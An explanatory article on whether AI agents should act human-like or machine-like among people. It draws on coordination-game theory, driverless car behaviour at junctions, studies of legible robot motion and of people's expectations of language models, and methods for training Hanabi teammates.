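# Should AI agents act like people or like machines in mixed human-AI populations?

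## What is the choice between human-like and machine-like conduct?

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal that people have set. Such agents now operate among people, driving taxis, playing games, holding conversations and trading on markets. A mixed population is a group in which people and AI agents repeatedly interact and affect one another's results. The designer of an agent for such a group must decide how far it should behave like the people around it. Human-like conduct means acting as people typically do in the same situation, whether or not the agent looks or sounds human. Machine-like conduct means following a consistent rule that differs noticeably from what people do.

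The New York Times article *Google's Driverless Cars Run into Problem* (Richtel and Dougherty, 2015) describes a 2009 test in which a Google self-driving car got stuck at a junction with a stop sign on every approach. Its software kept waiting for the human drivers to stop completely and let it go, but they kept inching forward. Autoblog (2015) described this creeping as a way to work out what other drivers are going to do. The Google car did not creep, and a driver who sees another car stay still may well conclude that it is giving way. An expert quoted in The Week blamed the problem on the car being "too safe".

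Google's engineers could make the car creep forward, or they could leave it alone and let local drivers learn that this kind of car moves only when everyone else has stopped. They made it creep. Johnson (2014) reported in *For Google's self-driving cars, learning to deal with the bizarre is essential* that by 2014 the cars inched forward decisively when their turn came, so that nobody would try to beat them through the junction. Whether that was the better choice, and whether it would also be better for a game partner or a chatbot, depends first on how people coordinate with each other.

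### Coordination games and conventions

Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each can keep right or left, and they pass safely only if both do the same. In the table below, the first number in each cell is driver A's result and the second is driver B's.

| | B keeps right | B keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps right | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A keeps left | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination game. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis described such games as situations where the parties' interests mostly coincide and there are at least two stable ways of fitting their actions together. "Stable" here means that each driver would do worse by switching alone, and neither would want the other to switch alone.

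Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will keep right. Keeping right is then worth *p* to A and keeping left is worth 1 − *p*, so A should keep right whenever *p* is above one half. A's choice depends only on what B is likely to do, not on any merit of the right-hand side. If the left really is better, so that two drivers who both keep left get 2 each, keeping left is worth 2(1 − *p*), and A should still keep right whenever *p* exceeds two thirds. In a country where 99 drivers in 100 keep right, the better side is worth 0.02 and the worse one 0.99. If a mismatch is worth −100 instead of 0, the threshold drops to just over one half, so the merits of either side matter less as collisions get worse.

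A tie at a four-way stop looks different, because one driver has to go while the other waits. Lewis described a similar case, in which a telephone call drops and the callers are reconnected only if one rings back and the other does not. He pointed out that the difference depends on how the actions are described. If both callers follow the rule "the original caller rings back", they are doing the same thing, and so are two drivers who follow the rule "the car on the right goes".

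The junction adds unequal risks, since going at the wrong moment is far worse than waiting at the wrong moment. Lewis worked through tables of this kind. In one, a player should commit only with more than 0.9 confidence that the other will do the matching thing, so a player with 0.8 confidence does better to hedge. A car whose software cannot interpret creeping never reaches the threshold, so it is sensible for the car to wait at every moment, but it never crosses the road.

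People rarely work any of this out, because they have conventions. A convention is a regular way of acting that each member of a group follows because each expects the others to follow it, where another way would have served as well. Lewis's full definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, is stricter. A regularity in how a group handles some recurring situation is a convention if the members all know the following, know that the others know it, and so on upwards:

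- everyone conforms to the regularity;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform;
- everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way;
- everyone wants general conformity, provided that at most one person fails to conform;
- there is some rival regularity, incompatible with the first, that everyone would want on the same terms.

Lewis later loosened this to allow for exceptions, as any account of driving must. The last condition makes a convention arbitrary, and the second keeps it going. People conform because they expect others to, and each time they do, they give others more reason to expect it. The convention at a junction is therefore whatever drivers there do and expect, which may differ from the handbook. In WUKY's radio interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the reporter Katherine Bindley said that drivers who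 tie at a four-way stop do not always yield to the car on the right, and that the more assertive driver usually goes first.

Conventions can start from an agreement, but many start without one. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described focal points, which are options that stand out so clearly that people choose them expecting others to do the same. For example, two strangers who must meet in New York and cannot communicate may both think of noon at Grand Central Terminal and guess that the other will too. Lewis observed that a focal point could even be uniquely bad, as long as people notice it and expect each other to notice it.

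The most common focal point is whatever worked last time, but Lewis found that a precedent can be followed in more than one way. Suppose I rang you yesterday, the line dropped, and I rang back. Today you ring me and the line drops again. Doing "the same as before" could mean that I ring back, or that the original caller does, which today is you. Every precedent fits countless patterns, and people can use precedents only because they mostly notice the same few. An AI agent with a different history may pick out another pattern that fits the past equally well.

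A norm is a shared rule that people think one ought to follow and may enforce with blame or punishment. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, notes that the penalties for breaking a social norm are informal, such as ridicule, gossip or exclusion, whereas the state sets and enforces legal rules. She also distinguishes social norms from moral ones by the excuses people accept. For example, it is reasonable to excuse not paying one's dues by saying that nobody else pays, but not to excuse cruelty by saying that others are cruel too.

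Lewis expected conventions to turn into norms, because someone who breaks a convention frustrates other people's wishes as well as their own and so invites reproach. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this is only a tendency, and that a group could in principle keep a convention without reproaching anyone. People will misjudge an agent that departs from a convention, but whether they also resent it may depend on whether the convention has become a norm.

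### What "human-like" can mean

People who ask for a human-like agent may want any of four things. The agent might follow a human convention, such as joining the back of a queue. It might reproduce the statistics of human behaviour, choosing each action about as often as people do. It might reproduce human errors. Or it might appear to be human, through its voice, face or name, or because nothing marks it as a machine.

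An agent can easily be human-like in one respect but not in another. A delivery robot with "ROBOT" painted on its side can queue politely without being mistaken for a person, and an anonymous program in an online game can pass for a person while playing moves that no person would play. Matching human statistics can even conflict with following human conventions. If an engineer pooled driving records from Britain and the United States in equal parts and built a car to match them, it would keep left on half its trips and right on the other half, which would be dangerous in both countries. An agent can also make errors exactly as often as people do but in places where no person would, and matching the human error rate in this way doesn't make it easier for its partners to work with.

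*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025), a dissertation on video-game agents, traces human-likeness to the limits of the body, the habits of the mind, and social and cultural consensus. In this scheme, slow reactions come from the body and conventions from consensus, so a designer can make an agent follow human conventions without giving it slow reactions.

Knowing how people behave is also different from behaving like them. Dent (2026), in *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis*, reported that Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, has built a virtual human driver called ReD to help its cars avoid accidents. A company can use a model of human drivers to keep its cars out of their way without making the cars drive like it.

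Human-like conduct also varies. Conventions differ between countries, and sometimes between towns. In Oberlin, Ohio, where Lewis grew up, the telephone system cut off local calls after three minutes, and residents had a settled practice about who called back. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that after Waymo made its cars more assertive, a San Francisco driver who watched two of them change lanes in a tunnel compared them to an aggressive New York taxi driver. She was complaining about driving that was human enough but typical of another city. Conduct also varies with skill, so a partner who has adjusted to a beginner will misjudge an expert, and it varies between individuals on the same street.

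Another resident told Bindley that she rolls through stop signs when it is safe. She does not want to sit behind a Waymo that makes a full stop on an empty street, but she does not entirely trust one to judge the risk. So she might not want a machine to drive the way she does, even if it could copy her perfectly.

### Predictable, legible, familiar, consistent

Both camps in this debate say they want agents that people can read, but they often mean different things by that. An agent is predictable if an observer can forecast its next action from its goal or past conduct. It is legible if an observer can infer its goal early from its actions. Roboticists have defined both ideas mathematically, but a four-way stop illustrates the difference. A car that never moves until every other car has stopped is highly predictable to anyone who knows that rule, but while it waits, other drivers can't tell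 whether it is about to pull out. A car that creeps forward is more legible because it signals that it is about to go. Brian Torcellini, who oversaw Google's test drivers, told Johnson that drivers use "a little bit of body language in your car" to show their intentions.

People also tend to confuse familiar conduct with consistent conduct. Conduct is familiar when it resembles what the observer already knows, and consistent when the same situation brings the same response. Human drivers are familiar but not very consistent. A lift behaves almost nothing like a human porter, yet people learn what it will do within a ride or two. The early Waymos were closer to the lift. Bindley said in the WUKY interview that when a Waymo and another car reached a stop at the same time, the Waymo would always let the other driver go first. No human driver is that deferential, but locals needed only a few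 encounters to learn the habit and plan around it.

That kind of knowledge takes time to build up, and a software change can make it outdated. Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian in Bindley's article, had just walked past the front of a Waymo on a crossing when it started to accelerate. Plenty of human drivers do the same, but the more human-like behavior was less predictable to Schreiber because he had learned to expect something else from these cars. It caught him off guard, and he guessed, correctly, that the company had changed the programming.

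### The two positions

The argument for human-like conduct starts from the conventions people already have. These conventions work, and an agent that follows them can coordinate with a stranger at the first meeting. People also predict one another, as Lewis described, by putting themselves in the other's place and working through the other's reasoning. This should work better the more the other resembles them. An agent that departs from custom gives up both advantages. It may also unsettle people. Fortune (2015) reported that people found the strict driving of Google's early cars unnatural and even alarming. An agent that always gives way also encourages people to take advantage of it. Nathaniel Fairfield, who led a software team on the Google project, told Johnson that if a car is always yielding, "basically everybody will just stomp on you all day."

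The opposing argument is that much of what people do is not worth copying. People can be careless, and a convention can persist even though it serves everyone badly. In one of Lewis's examples, hunters who could eat well by hunting a stag together each go off to catch rabbits, because each expects the others to do so. An agent that always matches local practice would catch rabbits too, and would make the practice harder to change. One simple rule, applied every time, may also be easier to learn than the varied habits of a whole city. On the roads, the obvious candidate for that rule is the law. Pixel Envy's blog post *Waymo Data Indicates Dramatic Safety Improvements Over Human Drivers* argues that driverless cars should obey the law and take their proper turn at an all-way stop, and that Waymo's good safety record probably comes from the caution and deference that the company has been giving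 up.

Much of the disagreement is about circumstances. The argument for human-like conduct is strongest where strangers meet briefly and a misunderstanding has serious consequences, because nobody has time to learn a new rule. The argument for machine-like conduct is stronger where people meet the same agents every day and the rule is simple enough to pick up.

Designers can also mix the two. Google's cars crept forward at stop signs as people do, but when a bush blocked the view of a turn on Johnson's 2014 ride, the car went round very slowly until its sensors could see, which few human drivers would have the patience to do. Mixing creates its own problem, because people who see an agent follow some human conventions may assume that it can follow the rest. A cyclist whose account appeared in The Robot Report met a Google car at a stop line and balanced on the pedals to let it go first. The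 car kept hesitating, apparently because its sensors picked up the small movements that kept the bicycle upright. Waymo's cars still have trouble of this sort. Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in November 2026 the company issued a recall, in the form of a software update, partly because of how its cars handled junctions where a person was directing traffic.

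## How do people predict what a machine will do next?

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, mathematically modeled the difference between predictable movement, which matches what people would expect, and legible movement, which reveals the robot's goal early. Their experiments supported the model's prediction that the two can conflict.

### Predictable and legible paths

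In the model, observers expect a machine to be efficient. When an observer already knows the machine's goal, the predictable path is the one that minimizes some measure, such as time or effort.

If the observer does not know the goal, each candidate goal G gets a probability that falls exponentially with the effort the agent would have wasted if it were heading for G:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−excess cost for G)

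The excess cost is the cost of the path so far, plus the lowest possible cost of getting from the current position to G, minus the lowest possible cost of getting from the start to G. P(G) is how likely the observer thought G was before the movement began. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the values are scaled so that the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1. A legible path keeps the probability of the true goal as high as possible over the whole movement, with the early moments counting most.

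Suppose a robot arm is reaching for a red cup that stands near a blue one, and the observer thinks the two equally likely.

| Path so far | Excess cost if heading for red | Excess cost if heading for blue | Observer's probability for red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 0.4 | 1 / (1 + 0.67) ≈ 60% |
| Exaggerated | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.20) ≈ 80% |

The direct path to the red cup takes the least effort, but it would also be a fairly good way to start towards the blue cup, so the observer stays unsure. If the arm swings wide, away from the blue cup, it uses 0.2 more effort, and the observer becomes much surer much earlier. But the wide path is less like the one that someone who already knew the arm's goal would expect.

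Observers' prior beliefs also matter. If they thought blue was four times as likely as red, perhaps because everyone who works there takes the blue cup first, they would put the probability of red at only 27% after seeing the direct path and 50% after seeing the exaggerated one. An agent that departs from a local convention therefore has to signal more strongly to be understood as soon as one that follows it.

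The same reasoning explains why drivers misread Google's early car at the four-way stop. A car that is about to go wastes time by standing still, but a car that is giving way does not. Each second that Google's car waited therefore made it seem more likely to be giving way, and creeping forward made that seem less likely.

Exaggeration helps only up to a point. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, tested this by capping how far a path could stray from what observers would expect. More legible paths helped novice observers identify the goal within the cap, but paths beyond it confused them and made them less confident. One likely reason is that the formula divides all the probability among the listed goals, whereas a person who sees a very odd movement may suspect that the arm is heading for neither cup, or that it is broken.

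### Tests with people and robots

In an early test of these ideas in real teamwork, *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people fill tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch ingredients from bins of the matching colour. Each participant worked with three versions of the robot, all of which took equally long to reach the cup. The functional version reached the cup without hitting anything but took a roundabout path that its planning software had found by random search. The predictable version moved efficiently, and the legible version exaggerated its movements.

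The most informative order had the cups close together and far from the robot. In that order, people worked out the goal 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. People were by far the slowest with functional motion, partly because the researchers had picked the least legible path from a small set that the software produced. When the cups stood well apart, legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion, since even a direct path made the goal clear.

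The evidence that legible motion sped up the whole task is weaker. Fifteen people finished sooner with it than with predictable motion, but the average difference was not statistically significant. Videos showed some participants guessing correctly and then looking back at the robot to check, which used up part of the time they had gained.

Participants also tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable, even though the researchers had defined the efficient motion as the more predictable one. In an online follow-up, 16 people watched videos of the two motions without having to coordinate with the robot, and about 70% of the time they picked the efficient motion as the one they had expected. Dragan and colleagues concluded that people who need to coordinate come to believe they had expected whatever was easy to work with. If so, a survey that asks users whether an agent is "predictable"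 may instead measure whether it was easy to work with.

A later study, *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026), examined which part of a robot's plans people need to read. In it, 45 people walked up and down a corridor two metres wide while a wheeled robot came the other way. Each person met five versions of the robot. The table shows how long before their closest approach the person and robot had secured a comfortable gap, and how competent people thought the robot was.

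| What the robot's movement signalled | Gap secured in advance (seconds) | Competence (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Passing side, reinforcing whichever side was emerging | 1.63 | 5.75 |
| Passing side, chosen to avoid the person's likely side | 1.16 | 5.66 |
| Passing side, fixed at random beforehand | 1.22 | 5.05 |
| Nothing beyond avoiding a collision | 0.28 | 5.05 |
| Destination | 0.08 | 4.62 |

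People in the corridor needed to know which side the robot would pass on. Signalling its destination was useless because they could already see that it was going to the other end.

The experiment also bears on whether a robot should follow human convention. When the robot signalled no side, people mostly chose one themselves, and in around four in five of these encounters the pair passed on the conventional side. The robot with a randomly fixed side broke that convention about half the time, yet people still settled on a side earlier with it than with the robots that signalled no side. A clear signal can therefore make up for an unconventional choice, at least in a quiet corridor. However, people rated the random robot no more competent than the robot that signalled nothing, and one complained that it "didn't adapt to my walking style".

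Some of the benefit may come from the robot getting out of the way when it moves early to one side, rather than from people predicting what it will do. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the two effects.

They then repeated the test on 45 new people, who listened to a recording and answered questions about it on a phone as they walked. In the researchers' version of the formula, distraction divides every cost by the same number. If that number is 2, the 80% in the cup example drops to 67% and the 60% to 55%. The signals still worked. Pairs secured a comfortable gap 2.35 and 1.78 seconds ahead with the two adaptive robots, and 0.81 seconds ahead with the one that didn't signal. But the distracted walkers did not rate the robots differently. Even in the first experiment, signalling a side did not make people more likely to say they could quickly tell where the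 robot was going. People can evidently respond to a robot's signal without noticing that it makes the robot easier to predict.

### What people assume about an AI they have not met

People can use a robot's movements as evidence of its goal. But someone playing a single round of a game against a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has no behavior to observe before choosing, so they can only rely on their assumptions about AI.

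In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) measured these assumptions with a guessing contest. Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins £3. If the others choose at random, their average will be about 50, so a guess in the low thirties or below looks sensible. If the others have worked that out too, a lower number is better, and repeating this reasoning leads to zero. Everyone choosing zero is the equilibrium, meaning nobody could do better by changing only their own number. Most people choose a number well above zero.

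The 72 students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who chose zero rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Of the 11 students who chose zero against the AIs, six said the models could reason their way to zero. Four expected the models to cooperate, so that everyone would tie and share the prize.

Both models had chosen 50. The students' mistake did not hurt them, because any guess below 50 beats two opponents who choose 50. In another game, the same mistake might have hurt them.

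The effect is also less certain than the averages make it look. All the students played against people first, so they may have chosen lower numbers later because they had thought about the game for longer. In three of the four sessions, they had already played several versions of the game before the matching one against people. In those sessions the gap shrank to about four points and was not statistically significant, although the share of zeros still rose from 5.6% to 16.7%. The models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, are long out of date.

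The students who expected cooperation had some reason to. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of experiments on how language models and people differ in strategic games, found that the models are generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people.

In an experiment by Brookins and DeBacker, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37% for people. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other. A review that cites the experiment also cites evidence that GPT-4 did worse than people in a game where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. An AI that often cooperates can still be bad at coordinating with a partner.

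Other evidence shows people assuming that an AI will choose much as they would themselves. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked 300 Americans to make choices about risk, waiting, generosity and strategy, and then to predict what a chatbot would choose on a user's behalf. Accurate predictions earned a bonus. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to the average human choice than to the choice of the model, GPT-4o. Each person's predictions also leaned towards their own choices. The researchers describe a prediction in this way:

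prediction = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + *r* × (AI's choice − average human choice)

Someone who understood the AI perfectly would have ρ = 0 and *r* = 1. Suppose you are predicting how many of 100 tokens the AI will give to a stranger. You would give 10, the average person gives 30 and the AI gives 50. If ρ is 0.5 and *r* is 0.25, values chosen only for illustration, you would predict 5 + 15 + 5 = 25, half of what the AI gives.

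Another 300 people predicted other people's choices. They leaned towards their own choices about as much, but their predictions were considerably more accurate. This supports the argument for human-like conduct, because putting oneself in another's place works better when the other is a person. But in a theoretical example, He and colleagues show that making an AI's choices somewhat closer to human ones can leave users worse off, because they start handing over decisions they should still make themselves.

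These results are consistent with the guessing contest. The students lowered their numbers against AI, but their average of 23 was still far from zero. They seem to have started from how a person would play and adjusted for a smarter opponent.

### From one answer to the next

After people see an AI succeed or fail, they use the result to judge what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of this. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had done on a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they kept their original estimate. A program trained to predict the revisions estimated a 46% chance of one after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

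AI abilities do not cluster the way human abilities do. People who saw one model work out an economic quantity correctly did not expect it to fail at basic arithmetic, but it did. Vafa and colleagues simulated users who rely on a model only when they are confident enough in it. Of eight models, GPT-4 matched expectations best when users needed to be more than 50% sure, but worst when they needed to be 99% sure, because its successes had led them to trust it too widely. The eight scores at 99% ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, so the result is a reason to guard against overconfidence but not a strong case for weaker models.

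Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found a similar pattern with school mathematics. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of the problems correctly, against 67% for people, and the problems people found hard were no harder for it than the others. Participants still expected it to struggle with those problems, though only about half as strongly as they expected a human to. Dreyfuss and Raux also showed parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot. Some were misunderstandings a person might have, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the question was which one to buy, while others were equally useless but stranger. Among parents who saw the stranger answers, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the rest. An AI can lose people's trust by making mistakes no person would make, even if it rarely makes them.

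### Does practice close the gap?

General experience with AI does not seem to help people much in predicting what it will do. One study found no evidence that people who had used AI more predicted it better. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they were not. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that such errors can persist through repeated use because it is hard to learn from feedback what an AI can do.

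Dreyfuss and Raux tested practice with feedback. Participants decided 60 times whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or to an AI, and saw each time whether their choice had succeeded. A colour marked each problem as one of two types. People succeeded on 78% of the first type and 23% of the second, while the AI succeeded on 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the first type to people and the second to the AI. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 55% of participants ended up with that policy, compared with 73% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the result suggests that a human-like appearance makes it harder to learn how a machine differs from a person.

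Most of these findings concern what an AI is good at, which rarely follows a simple rule. A consistent habit should be easier to learn, as it was for the people who noticed that early Waymos always gave way. It is still unclear whether the same holds for unfamiliar movement. Participants in the tea experiment worked with each robot for one round of four orders, and walkers in the corridor had about 80 seconds with each version. Dragan and colleagues left open whether people who see enough legible motion come to expect it.

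### Displays that announce what a car will do

A machine can also signal its next action without changing how it moves. Many researchers have proposed external displays that show what an automated car is about to do, unlike lamps that only mark it as automated. In the virtual-reality experiment *eHMI for All* (2026), for example, a strip of lights blinked as soon as the car was going to let someone cross.

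A display can raise the probability that an observer assigns to a machine's true goal without the machine taking a detour, but only if the observer knows what the display means. Displays need a convention because a signal such as a blinking light could mean "you go" or "I'm going". By contrast, people can interpret a car rolling forward without instruction, because a car that is about to go would do that.

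People can quickly learn to read an unfamiliar signal from a machine. *Directional Light-based External Human-Machine Interface with Onboarding* (2026) reports that a simple directional light on a car led pedestrians to start crossing sooner. Those who had received brief training benefited more at first, and immediately felt safer and trusted the car more. Untrained pedestrians gained the same confidence only after repeated exposure. This is fairly direct evidence that practice helps, at least when the signal is simple and always means the same thing.

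Pedestrians may not need displays on cars. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people decide whether to cross mostly from a car's speed, distance and movement. Displays shorten a crossing by about one second, which may not justify their cost. The paper's baseline is a car with no display that slows down, stops and rocks back slightly, as an ordinary petrol car does, so pedestrians can tell from its movement that it has stopped.

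Displays may also do harm. In the doctoral thesis *Optimizing external human-machine interfaces for pedestrian-autonomous vehicle interactions through mental workload analysis*, Yang warns that reading a display takes attention away from the rest of the traffic. That attention matters because a signal from one car doesn't show what the car in the next lane will do.

Better timing might reduce the burden. In a virtual-reality test, *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) found that a car's external display worked better when it responded to what the pedestrian seemed about to do than when it switched on at a fixed distance. This comparison can help designers decide when a display should switch on, but it does not show that a car needs one.

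*Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026), a review of the field, found that researchers still disagree about whether driverless cars need external displays and how to build them. Researchers have proposed many designs, but companies have put few of them on the road, and regulations permit only a minimal set of signals. For now, pedestrians have to predict what a driverless car will do mainly from how it moves.

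## Do AI teammates work better with people when they copy human play?

Teammates have to predict each other for a whole task, not just for a few seconds as a pedestrian does with a car. They also have to work out what each other's moves imply. Researchers mostly study this in cooperative games, where they can train agents in different ways and compare the scores.

The standard training method is self-play, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself, and moves that lead to high scores become more likely. Self-play has produced superhuman agents in chess and Go, but in cooperative games it tends to produce private codes. Suppose two copies are learning a card game in which they can communicate only through hints. Early on, one happens to hint "red" just before the other makes a useful discard. Training strengthens both habits, and after millions of games "red" means "discard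 your oldest card". In another training run, "blue" might come to mean the same thing. Either code is a convention much as Lewis described, except that only the agent and its copies share it.

Self-play agents play well with the partners they trained with but badly with unfamiliar ones. Carroll and colleagues showed this in 2019 with Overcooked, a video game in which players prepare meals together in a shared kitchen. Self-play agents cooperated badly with people. They also cooperate badly with one another if they come from separate training runs. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a newer version of the game. In one kitchen, self-play agents averaged 172 points with the partner they had trained with and 36 with a partner from another run. Both partners had learned by the same method, so the loss came more from mismatched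 habits than from a lack of skill.

### Hanabi and its hints

Ad hoc teamwork is cooperation between partners who have never trained together or made any agreement beforehand. Much of the evidence on it comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The cards come in five colours and are numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to build a pile of each colour in ascending order. Players see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player names a colour or number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. Each hint uses up one of eight tokens, which players recover by discarding. Each correctly played card scores a point, up to 25. A third wrong play ends the game, usually with a score of zero.

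Because hints are scarce, experienced players read more into them than their literal meaning. If I point out a single card in your hand, you may take it as a request to play that card. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, looked for evidence that partners share information this way. For every card played, they calculated the probability that it would fail, given only the literal hints and the visible cards. If eight equally likely possibilities remain and three of them are playable, the probability of failure is 5/8. In 425 games between people on the website hanab.live, this calculation predicted that 31.4% of plays would fail, but only 5.3% did. The difference of about 26 percentage points suggests that players' choice of hints gave their partners information beyond the literal meaning, though it does not show how much.

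*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) explains that a community of players publishes and teaches a system called the H-group conventions, so players on this site do not have to work out these meanings for themselves. An agent that joins them is entering a group that already has its own conventions.

### Ways to train a teammate

Behavioural cloning is the most direct way to copy people. Engineers use records of human games to train a program to output the move that the human player made in each situation. The program learns about the aim of the game only from those moves.

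In best response to a clone, engineers fix the clone's behaviour and train a new agent, by trial and error, to score as highly as possible with the clone as its partner. Let J(π, h) be the average score of an agent with strategy π whose partner behaves like h. Behavioural cloning aims for π = h, whereas best response looks for the π that makes J(π, h) largest. These can differ even on the narrow road from the first section. If 99 drivers in 100 keep right, a perfect clone keeps left on one trip in a hundred, but the best response follows the human convention and keeps right every time.

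Human-regularised training starts with a clone and improves it through self-play, with a penalty for straying from the way people play. The training minimises

(1 − λ) × game loss + λ × D(clone, agent)

The game loss falls as the agent learns to score better, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

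D(clone, agent) = Σ clone(a) × ln[clone(a) / agent(a)]

The sum runs over all possible moves *a*. Suppose that in some situation the clone gives a hint with probability 0.9 and discards with probability 0.1. If the agent uses the same probabilities, D is zero. If it chooses each move half the time, D is 0.37, and if it swaps the two probabilities, D is 1.76. The penalty grows without limit as the agent's probability of making a move that people often make approaches zero, but it stays small when the agent changes the probabilities only slightly.

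*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the penalty matters by setting λ to zero. The agents started as clones of human players but soon played worse, even with copies of themselves. They slowly improved again but did not return to human strategies, and they coordinated poorly with human-like partners.

Other methods try to prevent private codes without human data. Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, relies on symmetries in the rules. Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable, so the training software can relabel them for one of the two copies. A hint that one copy sends as "red" may then reach the other as "blue", so a code that depends on red stops working. However, engineers have to identify the symmetries in advance, and some arbitrary codes still work after the colours are relabelled, such as one in which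 any colour hint means "play" and any number hint means "discard".

Fictitious co-play (Strouse et al., 2021) trains an agent with varied partners. Engineers first train many self-play agents separately and save each one at several stages, so the partners range from clumsy to skilled. They then train a new agent to do well with all of them. This should prepare the new agent for people only if people play somewhat like one of these partners.

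Off-belief learning (Hu et al., 2021) changes how the agent interprets its partner's past moves. At level 1, the agent learns to treat those moves as if the partner had picked them at random, so it learns almost nothing from a "red" hint except that a card is red. This is close to grounded play, which means acting only on what the rules and observations establish, not on private codes. The agent still expects both players to act sensibly from now on, so it learns to give hints that a partner can use by taking them literally.

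A level-2 agent is trained to interpret past moves as if a level-1 agent had made them. If the level-1 agent tends to point out cards that are ready to play, a hint also becomes evidence that a card is playable. Level 3 builds on level 2 in the same way. Because every run starts from the literal meanings, separate runs tend to end up with compatible interpretations.

Higher levels are therefore no longer strictly grounded. When Fukushima and colleagues had copies of these agents play together, plays at level 1 failed 1.6 percentage points less often than the literal calculation predicted. At level 4 the difference was 19.9 points, not far below the figure for human pairs. Level-4 agents also use implied meanings, but these developed from the literal ones rather than from accidents of training.

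### Scores with simulated people

Testing every new agent with human players is slow and expensive, so Dizdarević and colleagues built simulated players called human proxies. They trained the proxies to imitate the play in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, then refined them with human-regularised training. Researchers who enter the challenge receive only 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games, and get one run of 1,000 games with the proxies. The table shows the first two-player results.

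| Method | Human games available for training | Average score (out of 25) | Error in predicting human moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | 1,858 | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 7.81 |
| Human-regularised training | 1,858 | 12.76 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 12.60 |
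| Behavioural cloning | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0.86 |
| Best response to a clone, full data | About 100,000 | 22.59 | 5.00 |

A low value in the last column means the agent gave a high probability to the moves people made. By that measure, the clone was the most human-like of the agents with little or no human data, but it was by far the worst teammate. The best response to a clone matched the human move 25% of the time, compared with 46% for the clone, but scored 17 points more.

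Modelling people is therefore different from imitating them. A good partner has to know what a person will do after a hint and what a person probably means by one. It can use that knowledge to choose moves a person would not choose.

Pure cloning fails partly because small errors build up. A two-player game lasts about 65 turns, so each player has about 33. If a clone has a 2% chance on each turn of making a move that leads to a situation not in its records, this will happen in about half of its games. The clone then has no human example to follow, and three wrong plays bring the score to zero. The clone's median score with the proxies was zero.

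More data helps a great deal. Clones trained on the full collection predicted 67% of human moves, up from 46%. They averaged about 19 points when playing with copies of themselves, but still scored zero in 11% to 18% of two-player games. Human-regularised training cut the share of zero scores to 0.1% or less and raised the average to almost 23, because the agents practised situations missing from the records. With the small collection, the same method started from a weak clone and penalised straying from it, which probably explains much of its poor score.

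Best response with full data scored 22.59, close to the 22.76 that the proxies scored with one another. The 22.59 may overstate how well the method works, because the agent trained with a clone built from the same games the researchers had used to make the proxies. Its training partner was therefore very similar to the partners it was tested with.

The ranking also changes with the number of players. With three players, human-regularised training scored 14.03 and best response scored 11.89. The researchers had no three-player version of the off-belief agent to test.

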